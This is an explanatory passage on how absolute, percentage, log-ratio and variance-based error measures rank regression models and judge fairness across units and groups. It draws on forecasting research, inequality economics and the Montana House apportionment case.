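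Relative noise is often greatest among low-value units, especially when the model predicts counts. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. That is 50% of the mean when the mean is 4, but 2% when it is 2,500. The supply-chain software company Blue Yonder warns managers that errors of 15% for fresh food and 65% for non-perishable goods do not show a difference in forecast quality, because relative errors depend on how fast products sell. However, an unusual mansion may be harder to value, relative to its price, than a standard flat, and choosing models by MAPE would then push down predictions for expensive homes the most.

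Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset is an extreme case. The asset's value averaged 1 but was often close to zero. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and predicted the correct mean for each day, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist's MAPE was about 18 times lower than the first forecaster's. The pessimist's MAE was also lower, but only slightly, at 0.96 compared with 0.97.

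The same tendency appears in real forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining share-price forecasts. Methods that always gave a result below the mean or median forecast generally scored better on measures based on percentage error, while methods that gave higher results ranked better on measures that divide by the prediction.

The (−1)-median is not wrong in itself, but it is hard to think of a decision for which it would be the natural choice. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) recommends deciding first what the forecast is for, then which summary of the possible outcomes that purpose requires, and only then which error measure to use. For example, a dispatcher who wants to match average demand needs the mean.

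### The log of the ratio

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, proposes replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the prediction-to-actual ratio, ln(*ŷ* / *y*). A perfect prediction scores 0, a prediction of twice the true value scores +0.69, and a prediction of half the true value scores −0.69. For small errors, the score is close to the ordinary percentage error. For example, a prediction 10% too high scores 0.095.

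The log ratio removes percentage error's limit on the penalty for low predictions. Predicting one-twentieth of the true value is a 95% error and predicting 20 times the true value is a 1,900% error, but their log ratios are −3.0 and +3.0. The two neighbourhoods whose homes the model values at half and at double their price would also have log ratios of equal size.

The log ratio also fits the first premise of the argument for relative error better when losses are large. If losing a given fraction of one's wealth always hurts equally, then losing half and later half of what remains should hurt the same amount each time. With the second loss, the log ratio doubles from −0.69 to −1.39, whereas the total percentage loss rises only from 50% to 75%.

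Tofallis proves that a model fitted by minimising the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean, which equals the median when the outcome is lognormal. Minimising the absolute log ratio targets the median for any positive outcome, because taking logarithms does not change which value is in the middle. In Tofallis's simulations, where the noise multiplied the true value, the log ratio was far better than MAPE for choosing between models.

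Targeting the median is an improvement, but not enough for accurate totals. With *s* = 0.8, the median is 73% of the mean, so a health plan that budgeted the median cost for each patient would expect to run 27% short. Multiplying each prediction by exp(*s*²/2) (1.38 here) restores the mean if the outcomes really are lognormal. The correction requires a good estimate of *s* for each kind of unit, because a single correction for all units would still leave predictions too low for the noisiest ones.

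### The average of ratios and the ratio of totals

An auditor who wants to know whether a model's predictions are too high or too low in relative terms can average each unit's ratio of predicted to true value, or divide the total of the predictions by the total of the true values. In this example, the two methods give different directions for the error.

| | True value | Prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
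| Cheap home | $100,000 | $150,000 | 1.50 |
| Expensive home | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 0.90 |
| Average of ratios | | | 1.20 |
| Ratio of totals | $1,100,000 | $1,050,000 | 0.95 |

The model's valuations are 20% too high when measured by the average of ratios, but about 5% too low when measured by the ratio of totals. The average of ratios gives equal weight to each home, while the ratio of totals gives equal weight to each dollar, so the expensive home has ten times the weight of the cheap one. The Washington State Department of Revenue (2023) uses both to check property assessments and considers the ratio of totals appropriate for estimating the total value of a set of properties. The State of Indiana's *2026 Level I Ratio Study* (2026) divides one of these measures by the other to test whether high-value and low-value properties are assessed differently. Audits of health-insurance payments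 also use ratios of totals, called "predictive ratios".

The same choice arises when direction does not matter. In the example, the MAPE is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%. The weighted MAPE is the total absolute error of $150,000 divided by the total value of $1.1 million, or 13.6%. It equals the MAE divided by the mean true value, so it always ranks models on the same data in the same order as the MAE. Although it is expressed as a percentage, it gives small units as little weight as the MAE does.

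Blue Yonder illustrates this with two models of national income. The first has errors of 3% for the United States and 200% for Tuvalu, and the second has errors of 4% and 10%. The second model has a much lower MAPE, 7% compared with 101.5%. But the first has a lower weighted MAPE, almost exactly 3% compared with 4%, because Tuvalu's economy is too small to affect the total. Blue Yonder prefers to treat the countries equally. That makes sense for comparing how well a model works for each country, but a forecaster who needs only the two countries' combined income would reasonably choose the first model.

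Noise can also make the two methods disagree, even when a model predicts the correct mean for every unit. With lognormal outcomes, the expected ratio for such a model is exp(*s*²), which is 1.04 when *s* is 0.2 and 1.90 when *s* is 0.8. If two groups have these values of *s*, the average of ratios will make it look as if the model nearly doubles the noisier group's values. The ratio of totals will be close to 1 for both groups if they are large. But real errors can be missed with the ratio of totals. For the two homes above, it doesn't show the 50% overvaluation of the cheap home, because the model undervalues the expensive home by more dollars.

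## When absolute and percentage verdicts must conflict

Suppose a model misses the price of a $100,000 home by $10,000 and the price of a $500,000 home by $30,000. The expensive home has the larger error in dollars, but the cheaper home has the larger percentage error, 10% compared with 6%. Whether the two measures disagree about a pair of units depends only on the ratio of their errors and the ratio of their sizes.

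Let *R* be the high true value divided by the low one, and let *r* be the high-value unit's absolute error divided by the low-value unit's. For these homes, *R* is 5 and *r* is 3. The high-value unit has the larger absolute error when *r* is above 1. Percentage errors divide each error by its true value, so their ratio is *r*/*R*, and the low-value unit has the larger percentage error when *r* is below *R*. The verdicts therefore conflict exactly when

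1 < *r* < *R*

| Ratio of absolute errors, *r* | Larger absolute error | Larger percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | low-value unit | low-value unit |
| exactly 1 | equal | low-value unit |
| between 1 and *R* | high-value unit | low-value unit |
| exactly *R* | high-value unit | equal |
| above *R* | high-value unit | high-value unit |

When the two measures conflict, the high-value unit always has the larger absolute error and the low-value unit the larger percentage error. The more the units differ in size, the wider the range of errors over which the measures disagree. For homes worth $100,000 and $110,000, they disagree only if the error on the more expensive home is between 1 and 1.1 times the error on the other. For zones with 4 and 2,500 ride requests, they disagree if the error on the busier zone is between 1 and 625 times the error on the other.

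Parity of absolute error requires *r* = 1, and parity of percentage error requires *r* = *R*. Both can hold only if *R* = 1, meaning the true values are equal, or if both errors are zero, which leaves *r* undefined. A model that makes an error on either of two units of different size must therefore fail at least one of the tests.

We should usually expect the two verdicts to conflict. Coleman (2025) observes in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* that in data such as the populations of different areas, errors tend to grow with the true value but shrink as a share of it. That puts *r* between 1 and *R*. Random noise in counts behaves this way because it grows with the square root of the expected count.

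### Dividing by a power of the true value

Absolute and percentage error are special cases of one formula:

scaled error = |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*ᵏ

The number *k* is the scaling exponent. With *k* = 0 the denominator is 1, which leaves the absolute error. With *k* = 1 the result is the percentage error, and with *k* = 0.5 it is the error divided by the square root of the true value.

For two units, the ratio of the high-value unit's scaled error to the low-value unit's is *r*/*R*ᵏ. This ratio falls as *k* rises, and it reaches 1 when *R*ᵏ = *r*. Taking logarithms gives the exponent at which the verdict flips:

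*k*\* = ln *r* / ln *R*

Below *k*\*, the high-value unit has the larger scaled error; above it, the low-value unit does. For the two homes, *k*\* is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. Absolute and percentage error conflict whenever *k*\* is between 0 and 1.

The table applies the formula to the three predictors from the earlier example, using the units with true values of 4 and 2,500, for which *R* is 625. Predictor A is always 10 too high, B is 10% too high, and C is too high by the square root of the true value.

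| Predictor | Error on the unit worth 4 | Error on the unit worth 2,500 | *r* | *k*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 250 | 625 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

Any other pair of units gives the same three answers, because each predictor's errors follow an exact power of the true value. For C and the units worth 4 and 100, for example, *r* is 5, *R* is 25 and *k*\* is again 0.5. Real errors are less regular, so different pairs will have different flip points.

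For two units, reporting the flip point *k*\* shows how far the verdict depends on the scale. If *k*\* is 0.05, the low-value unit has the larger scaled error for nearly every exponent between 0 and 1, and only measures very close to absolute error give the opposite result. If it is 0.5, the verdict depends heavily on the choice of scale. If it is negative or above 1, absolute error, percentage error and every measure between them agree.

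The flip point does not show how large the errors are. Misses of $10 and $30 on the same two homes also give 0.68. The flip point can also be extreme when the units are nearly the same size. With errors of $10,000 and $12,000 on homes worth $100,000 and $101,000, *k*\* is about 18, which means the difference in size is far too small to account for the difference in error.

### Asking someone which exponent to use

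If the verdict depends on the exponent, somebody has to choose one. Coleman proposes working it out from the preferences of an impartial decision-maker, who rates how acceptable various errors would be for various true values, from 0% to 100%. Subtracting each rating from 100 gives a loss. A regression on logarithms then fits the formula

loss = |error|*ᵖ* × (true value)*ᵠ*

The fitted *p* shows how much more heavily the person penalises large misses, and −*q*/*p* is their scaling exponent. An auditor could compare this exponent with the flip point. Someone with an exponent of 0.4 would judge the prediction for the $500,000 home to be worse, because the verdict doesn't flip until the exponent reaches 0.68.

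Coleman's assumptions exclude both absolute error (an exponent of 0) and percentage error (an exponent of 1). The exponent must be above 0 because an error of 500 is serious when the true value is 1,000 and trivial when it is 1 million. It must be below 1 because a given percentage error should count for more in a larger place. The first requirement is hard to dispute for populations, but the second depends on what the predictions are for. Someone who thinks every town deserves an equally good estimate would reject it. Coleman also assumes that the decision-maker cares about overall accuracy and not about any particular area, so the method was not designed to settle what is fair to each area.

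Coleman's example shows how much this matters to a small place. Six areas have populations from 100 to 100,000, and a set of estimates is off by 2% in each. An alternative set halves the error to 1% in the five larger areas but raises it to 10% in the smallest. The alternative has a worse MAPE, 2.5% compared with 2%. Coleman also scores both sets with the Webster rule, which squares each error and divides by the true value, so its scaling exponent is 0.5. The alternative does much better by this rule, with an average loss of 2.9 compared with 11.08.

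The two measures also disagree about which area fares worst under the alternative estimates. The largest area's error is 1,000 people and the smallest area's is 10, so *r* is 100, *R* is 1,000 and the verdict changes at two-thirds. The smallest area's percentage error is ten times the largest area's, but its loss under the Webster rule is a tenth as large.

Other proposals also use exponents between 0 and 1. One for the US Census Bureau's local estimates of income and poverty divides the absolute error by the square root of the true value. In Bryan's proposal, the exponent depends on the range of true values in the data. The exponent is about 0.63 when the range is 10,000 and 0.45 when it is 1 million. Adding one very large city to the data could therefore reverse the verdict on two small towns, even though their estimates had not changed.

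### Why groups can break the rule

The condition 1 < *r* < *R* is exact for two units, but not always for the averages of two groups. Suppose a low-value group has two homes worth $100,000 each, and a high-value group has one worth $50,000 and one worth $950,000. The average values are $100,000 and $500,000, so *R* is 5. The table shows three possible sets of errors, in thousands of dollars.

| Errors in low-value group | Errors in high-value group | MAE, low and high | MAPE, low and high |
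|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 10 and 20 | 10% and 21% |
| 20, 20 | 25, 5 | 20 and 15 | 20% and 25% |
| 10, 10 | 9.44, 10.56 | 10 and 10 | 10% and 10% |

In the top row, the ratio of the MAEs is 2, which lies between 1 and 5, yet both measures show larger errors in the high-value group. In the middle row, the low-value group has the larger MAE and the high-value group has the larger MAPE, a conflict that is impossible between two units. In the bottom row, the groups have equal MAEs and equal MAPEs even though their average values differ and none of the errors is zero.

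All three exceptions arise because the high-value group contains a cheap home. Its percentage error is large and gets half the weight in the group's MAPE, but its low price hardly affects the group's average value. The two-unit rule holds exactly for groups if the auditor uses the weighted MAPE. Dividing by the group's total true value removes the cheap home's extra influence, but it also hides how badly the model may have valued that home.

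Checking only exponents of 0 and 1 can also miss a disparity between groups. In the bottom row, the groups are equal at both, but at 0.5 the low-value group's average scaled error is about 19% larger. An auditor comparing groups should therefore calculate the average scaled error at several exponents, because the verdict can change more than once or not at all.

### Which changes leave inequality as it was

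Choosing an exponent is partly an ethical decision, similar to one economists have long debated about incomes. In 1976 the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm contrasted relative inequality measures, which stay the same when every income is multiplied by the same number, with absolute measures, which stay the same when every income rises by the same amount. He called relative measures "rightist", absolute measures "leftist" and anything in between "centrist", according to Developing Economics' *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017).

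The contrast applies to predictions if a city uses them to share out money. Suppose three zones have true needs of 4, 100 and 2,500, and each receives the amount predicted for it. Predictor A adds 10 to every amount, so the gap between the largest and smallest stays at 2,496, but their ratio falls from 625 to 179. Predictor B adds 10% to every amount, so the ratio stays at 625, but the gap grows to about 2,746. With predictor C, the gap grows slightly, to 2,544, and the ratio falls to 425. A therefore leaves absolute inequality unchanged, B leaves relative inequality unchanged, and C increases absolute inequality while reducing relative inequality.

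The comparison works only when every error has the same sign. If a model predicts 10 too much for the smallest zone and 10 too little for the largest, the absolute errors are equal, but the predicted gap between the zones is 20 smaller than the actual gap. Who benefits also depends on how the prediction is used. Predictor A's extra 10 is a large gain for the smallest zone if the prediction sets its funding, but a large loss if it sets a tax.

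The absolute and relative views of inequality both have uncomfortable consequences. S. Subramanian of the Madras Institute of Development Studies objects that, on the absolute view, incomes of $0 and $1 million are as unequal as incomes of $1 million and $2 million, which few people would accept. On the relative view, doubling incomes of $1,000 and $1 million leaves inequality unchanged, although the poorer person gains $1,000 and the richer one gains $1 million.

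*Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers use relative measures for incomes. This only weakly supports using percentage error to judge predictions of something the unit does not own, such as a medical bill.

*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) studied child deaths and access to care in 43 countries and reported no consensus on whether relative or absolute measures of health inequality were more meaningful. Suppose annual deaths per 100,000 people fall from 200 to 120 in a poor group and from 100 to 50 in a rich group. The difference between the groups shrinks from 100 to 70, but the ratio of the poor group's rate to the rich group's rises from 2 to 2.4.

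The measure people see can change what they conclude from the same data. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, gave 40 students graphs of death rates in two populations before and after an imaginary health programme. When the difference had fallen but the ratio had risen, the students judged that inequality had increased about a third of the time. They then saw the same data with an added graph of either the ratio or the difference. The share of judgements that inequality had increased rose to 70% among those shown the ratio and was 25% among those shown the difference. When the two measures moved in the same direction, the choice of graph had no detectable effect. The sample was small, but readers of a fairness audit that reports only one measure face much the same problem.

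Technical arguments for one side are often weaker than they look. According to *When the technical is also normative*, a relative measure is useful for comparing health spending between countries because it does not depend on the currency. But the ratio of two groups' MAEs does not depend on the currency either, as the example in dollars and cents showed.

Percentage error also has a technical weakness: which forecast looks worse can depend on whether one counts a quantity or its opposite, such as occupied or empty hospital beds. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that relative inequality in an illness can likewise differ depending on whether one counts the people who have it or the people who do not. Suppose two hospitals have 100 beds each. One has 95 occupied and a forecast of 96, and the other has 50 occupied and a forecast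 of 52. Counting occupied beds, the errors are 1.1% and 4%, so the half-full hospital has the worse forecast. Counting empty beds, they are 20% and 4%, so the nearly full hospital does. The absolute errors are 1 and 2 beds either way.

### Montana's second seat

A dispute over seats in the US House of Representatives brought the choice between absolute and relative differences before the Supreme Court. The Constitution requires Congress to divide the seats among the states by population. But each state must have a whole number of seats, and districts cannot cross state lines, so some states inevitably have larger districts than others. Deciding which division is most equal requires a measure of that difference.

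In the 1920s, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences proposed a test for dividing seats among states. A division is satisfactory if moving one seat between any two states would not reduce the discrepancy between their districts. Which method passes depends on how one measures the discrepancy.

| Method | What it minimises between any two states |
|---|---|
| Dean (harmonic mean) | absolute difference in people per representative |
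| Webster (major fractions) | absolute difference in representatives per person |
| Hill (equal proportions) | relative difference in either |

The committee recommended the Hill method, partly because it gives the same answer whether one counts people per representative or representatives per person. It also ranked in the middle of the five workable methods in how much it favoured small states. Congress adopted it in 1941. Coleman's Webster rule comes from the rival Webster method, which minimises the sum of each state's squared error divided by its true value, where the true value is the state's exact share of the seats and the prediction is its whole number of seats.

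After the 1990 census, the Hill method reduced Montana from two seats to one, and the state sued. According to the opinion in *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), reproduced on FindLaw, the 50 states had 249,022,783 people and 435 seats, so the ideal district had 572,466 people. Montana's single district had 803,655 people, 231,189 above the ideal. Two districts would each have been 170,638 below it. The Dean method would have moved one seat from Washington State to Montana and left every other state's seats unchanged.

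| | Hill | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's seats | 1 | 2 |
| People per district in Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
| Washington's seats | 9 | 8 |
| People per district in Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
| Absolute difference between the states | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| Relative difference between the states | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| Difference in representatives per million people | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The absolute difference in district size was smaller under the Dean method, but the relative difference, which is the gap divided by the size of the smaller district, was smaller under Hill. The gap under Hill was 1.25 times the gap under Dean, and the smaller district was 1.35 times as large. The two measures must disagree because 1.25 lies between 1 and 1.35. If the gap is divided by the smaller district's size raised to a power, the verdict changes from Dean to Hill at a power of about 0.73.

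Choosing between an absolute and a relative measure did not settle the answer, because each could be calculated in more than one way. The absolute difference favoured Hill when measured in representatives per person, but not when measured in people per representative. Montana's single district is 40.4% larger than the ideal size, while its two districts would each be 29.8% smaller, so the ordinary percentage error, which divides by the ideal size, favours a second seat. Dividing by the smaller number instead puts the two small districts 42.5% from the ideal and leaves the single district at 40.4%, which favours the single seat.

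A three-judge federal court sided with Montana, two to one, and held that absolute differences in district size were the right standard because earlier cases had required equal districts within each state. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that courts had not had to choose between absolute and relative differences in the earlier cases, because within a state the same changes reduce both and districts can be almost exactly equal. Between states, large differences are unavoidable and the choice matters. The Court wrote that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" to the question of which measure was better.

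The Court held that Congress had acted within its constitutional authority and that its apparently good-faith choice of a method deserved deference. It also saw value in a fixed rule that applies automatically after every census, because this avoids partisan arguments over each new set of figures. The original choice of rule may itself have been partisan. In 1941 the Hill method gave a seat to Arkansas, a Democratic state, that would otherwise have gone to Michigan, which leaned Republican. Congress voted along party lines, except for Michigan's Democrats, who opposed the bill.

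## Equal spread: the variance of per-unit error

No real model makes exactly the same error on every unit, so an auditor may want to know how far from equal the errors are. One measure of this is the variance of per-unit error. The auditor first averages the model's errors for each unit, for example over all the nights on which it forecast a zone's rides, and then calculates the variance of those averages across units:

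*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*eᵢ* − *ē*)²

Here *eᵢ* is the average error for unit *i*, *ē* is the mean of those averages and *n* is the number of units. *V* is zero when every unit has the same average error. Like the MSE, *V* is on a squared scale, so its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret.

The variance can be calculated without group labels, so it is useful when nobody has recorded any. Federated learning, for example, trains one model across many devices without collecting their data, and researchers compare how much its accuracy varies from device to device. In recommender systems, variance suits the idea that similar users or items should get similar outcomes. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls this consistent fairness and finds that it is the most common definition in the more than 60 papers reviewed. Some forecasters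 of traffic and air pollution also use variance to measure fairness.

### The choice of scale remains

The formula does not specify which error to average. The table gives the variance for the three predictors from the running example, with percentage errors written as fractions, so 250% is 2.5.

| Predictor | Variance of absolute errors | Variance of percentage errors |
|---|---|---|
| A (always 10 too high) | 0 | 1.33 |
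| B (always 10% too high) | 13,332 | 0 |
| C (too high by the square root) | 441 | 0.044 |

A's errors are the most even on one scale and the least even on the other, and B's are the reverse, so variance can't settle whether to use absolute or percentage error. Variance can also depend heavily on one very small unit. Without the unit worth 4, A's variance of percentage errors would be 0.002.

The ranking can reverse with real models too. *FairSTG* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of traffic speed at 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles County. For forecasts an hour ahead, the model MTGNN had a lower variance of absolute errors than D²STGNN (47.7 versus 49.5) but a higher variance of percentage errors (0.160 versus 0.143). The differences are small, but a city that wanted the more even model would still have to choose between absolute and percentage errors.

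Squared units also make variances easy to misread. Lin and colleagues point out, as evidence of unfairness, that the variance of the absolute errors is about 14 times the MAE. But that multiple depends on the unit of speed, and would be about 23 in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. The standard deviation is about twice the MAE in either unit.

### Variation between units and within them

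*FairSTG* takes the variance of error across individual forecasts, each for one sensor at one time, rather than across the sensors' average errors. This variance therefore combines differences between sensors with changes over time at the same sensor.

Suppose a model forecasts rides in two zones. If its forecasts alternate between 10 too high and 10 too low in both zones, the variance of all its signed errors is 100, but each zone's average signed error is zero, so *V* is zero. If its forecasts are always 10 too high in one zone and always 10 too low in the other, the variance of all its signed errors is still 100, but *V* is also 100 because the average signed error now differs between the zones.

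Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare the variance of errors within each group as well as the groups' mean errors. The variance shows whether the model's errors vary more for one group, but not whether its predictions are always too high for one and too low for the other. When each unit has only one observation, as with houses that sell once, nobody can distinguish lasting differences between units from chance.

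### Why R² misleads when comparing groups

R², the share of variance explained, also involves a variance, but mainly that of the true values:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the true values)

Two groups with identical errors can have very different R² because their true values vary by different amounts. In this example, prices are in thousands of dollars, and the errors in both groups are +10, −10, −10 and +10.

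| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 240, 245, 255, 260 |
| Average true value | 250 | 250 |
| MAE | 10 | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of true values | 12,500 | 62.5 |
| R² | 0.99 | −0.60 |

By R², the model looks almost perfect for group *a* and poor for group *b*, where R² is negative. A negative value means that predicting the group's average for every home would give a lower mean squared error. In an extreme case from *Representable but Unlearned* (2026), a neural network had an R² of about −94 on a group of 20 data points, although its absolute error there was not large. R² was so low because the true values in that group had a variance of only 0.0007.

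Geneticists face this problem with polygenic scores, which predict traits such as height from many genetic variants. To judge how well a score carries over to people of other ancestries, they usually measure its R² within each group. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* warns that R² is not comparable across datasets and can be arbitrarily low even when the model is correct. A lower R² in one group is therefore weak evidence that the model makes larger errors there.

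A low R² within a group can still be evidence that the predictions don't distinguish its units well. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, predicted the wealth of small areas in ten countries from satellite images. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas. They suggest that much of the national accuracy comes from telling urban areas from rural ones. Like R², a rank correlation tends to fall when the true values are closer together, so the lower figures don't show that errors were larger within urban or rural areas. But an aid programme that looks for the poorest fifth of villages needs to tell villages apart, and simulated programmes of this kind were less accurate than nationwide ones.

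### Equal errors of 300

A predictor that misses every unit in the running example by 300 has an error variance of zero. Predictor B misses them by 0.4, 10 and 250, and its error variance is 13,332. B's error is smaller for every unit, yet an auditor who looked only at variance would prefer the first predictor.

Philosophers have long raised this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, against theories that value equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies it to fairness measures that depend only on the gap between groups. In one of its examples, a city could make the distribution of public housing perfectly equal by abolishing it, and a strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would have to call that an improvement.

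Egalitarians usually reply that hardly anyone is a strict egalitarian. Most also value welfare, so they can say that errors of 300 for everyone are better in one respect and much worse overall. Others value equality for its effects, such as less stigma or conflict. These replies defend equality well as one value among several, but they don't support using variance as the only score. Someone who cares about both equality and accuracy also needs to know how large the errors are.

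Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help the worse-served group. If a dispatcher improves forecasts for the outlying zones by moving analysts away from the city centre, the objection doesn't apply, because the centre's loss makes the gain elsewhere possible. They propose instead requiring a minimum level of performance for every group. In regression, a cap on each group's error sets such a minimum.

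Levelling down becomes a practical risk when the training objective includes variance. Slightly raising any below-average error alone reduces the variance. For predictor B, raising the error on the smallest unit from 0.4 to 1.4 cuts the variance from 13,332 to 13,275. If the objective is the MAE plus *w* times the variance, it improves when the prediction gets slightly worse for any unit whose error is more than 1/(2*w) below the average. For the traffic data, Lin and colleagues gave the variance a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the objective's other terms, this puts the threshold at 1 on the scale of the training errors.

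Their results on the Los Angeles data show some levelling down. When they added their method to MTGNN, the MAE of the least accurate 30% of forecasts fell from 10.06 to 9.93, while that of the most accurate 30% rose from 0.169 to 0.183. The overall MAE for hour-ahead forecasts rose from 3.50 to 3.55, which suggests that the forecasts in between also became less accurate. But on two smaller datasets, of air pollution in Chinese cities and the temperature of electricity transformers, both the most and least accurate forecasts improved.

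### Which units have the larger errors

Swapping predictor B's errors, so that it was off by 250 on the unit worth 4 and by 0.4 on the unit worth 2,500, would not change the variance of its absolute errors. A city could not tell from this variance whether forecasts were worse for its poorest or richest districts.

The variance also doesn't show whether a few units have unusually large errors or unusually small ones. Errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 have a variance of 300, and so do errors of 50, 50, 50 and 10, even though one unit needs better predictions in the first case and three do in the second.

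The variance of per-unit error does not depend on which unit has which error. Economists who study incomes call this property anonymity and consider it a virtue, because who holds which income should not affect how unequal a society is. But a fairness audit is often meant to find out who is worse off, so it also needs each unit's error, or at least the average error for each size group.

### Differences that arise by chance

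Even if a model is equally accurate for every unit, the measured errors will differ. Suppose an auditor has 9 nights of forecasts for each zone, and the absolute errors within a zone have a standard deviation of 7.5 rides from night to night. The average of 9 independent errors then has a standard deviation of 7.5/√9, or 2.5 rides. The measured averages will therefore have a variance of about 6.25 across zones, even if every zone has the same true error.

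In general, if σᵢ² is the variance of a unit's individual errors and *mᵢ* is its number of observations,

expected observed variance = true variance + average of (σᵢ² / *mᵢ*)

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) recommends estimating the last term from the data, subtracting it, and replacing any negative result with zero. If the observed variance between zones is 10.25, subtracting 6.25 leaves 4, so the true standard deviation is about 2 rides, not 3.2. If the observed variance is 5, the estimate is zero. This correction requires an observed variance calculated with a divisor of *n* − 1 instead of *n*.

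The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If a storm spoils the forecasts for three nights in a row, the 9 nights contain less information than 9 independent ones, and the correction will be too small. More data reduces the chance variation only slowly. To cut it from 2.5 rides to 0.5, the auditor would need 225 independent nights for each zone.

Bootstrapping, the usual way to add a margin of error, can make the problem worse because it recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the data, which adds more sampling noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a model was equally accurate, so the true variance was zero. The 95% bootstrap intervals never included zero, even with the correction above. With a second correction for the noise from resampling, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

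The corrections can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 in US census data. Without correction, the model's true-positive rate seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. After both corrections, the intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, with people over 85 making up 0.1% of the test data, and there was too little data to tell whether the model was fair to them.

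Other measures of disparity have the same upward bias. With 20 zones and the figures above, the gap between the best and worst zones would average about 9 rides even if every zone had the same true error (assuming the averages follow a bell curve). Dividing the same data into more groups also tends to make the groups look more unequal, because each has fewer observations. An auditor who compares 40 language groups with 15 age groups may therefore conclude that language matters more, simply because there are more language groups.

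### Alternatives to the variance

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It doesn't change when dollars become cents, and property assessors use a related figure, the coefficient of dispersion, to check how consistent their valuations are. Generalised entropy indices, which economists use to measure income inequality, are a wider family. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, propose them for algorithms. For amounts *bᵢ* with mean μ, and a chosen number α other than 0 or 1, the index is

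(1 / (*n*α(α − 1))) × Σ [(*bᵢ*/μ)^α − 1]

With α = 2, the generalized entropy index is half the square of the coefficient of variation (CV). The Jain index is 1 / (1 + CV²), so all three measures rank models in the same order.

The table applies these measures to absolute errors. The last row adds 100 to each of B's errors.

| Absolute errors | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Entropy index (α = 2) | Worst error |
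|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B: 0.4, 10, 250 | 13,332 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 250 |
| C: 2, 10, 50 | 441 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 50 |
| 300, 300, 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 100.4, 110, 350 | 13,332 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 350 |

Increasing each of B's errors by 100 leaves the variance unchanged but cuts the coefficient of variation by more than half. In Kolm's terms, variance is an absolute measure of inequality and the coefficient of variation is a relative one. Relative measures make sense for incomes, where an extra $100 for everyone helps the poor proportionally more. For errors, they are arguably worse than the variance, because a model can improve its score by becoming less accurate on every unit.

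Speicher and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring benefits instead of errors. For yes/no decisions, their benefit is the prediction minus the true value plus 1, so an undeserved "yes" counts as 2, a correct decision as 1 and an undeserved "no" as 0. For numerical predictions, someone has to define a benefit that is never negative, such as 1,000 minus the absolute error. With that benefit, adding 100 to each of B's errors makes the index slightly worse, as it should, but equal errors of 300 still score a perfect zero.

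However, the size of the index now depends on an arbitrary constant. For two units with errors of 10 and 20, the index is 0.056 when calculated from the errors, but 0.000013 when calculated from a benefit defined as 1,000 minus the error. An auditor could make almost any disparity look negligible by choosing a large enough constant.

Worst-group error, the largest average error of any group, is the only measure in the table that is higher for both of the last two rows than for B. Increasing the error of a better-served group never lowers it. Minimising it is the max-min approach, which recommender researchers call Rawlsian maximin fairness after the philosopher John Rawls.

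But the worst error doesn't measure how well the other groups are predicted, and the group with the largest error may be the hardest to predict. The worst error also depends on the choice of scale. Of the original three predictors, B has the worst absolute error and A has the worst percentage error.

Reporting several measures together therefore makes sense. For models that predict medical risk, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, calculate the gap in error rates between every pair of groups and report the average, maximum and variance of those gaps. When only one group among many is badly served, the average gap can be small even though the maximum is large. The variance, which is of the gaps rather than of the groups' errors, helps show whether one extreme group causes the gaps or all the groups differ.

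### Splitting the spread between and within groups

When units belong to groups, the variance of per-unit error splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the variance that would remain if every unit had its group's average error. The within-group part is the average of the variances inside the groups, weighted by the number of units in each. Generalised entropy indices split in a similar way, with different weights.

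In the table, two models predict values for four units, two in each group. Both have an overall MAE of 25.

| | Errors in group *a* | Errors in group *b* | Between groups | Within groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10, 30 | 20, 40 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Model 2 | 5, 45 | 10, 40 | 0 | 312.5 | 312.5 |

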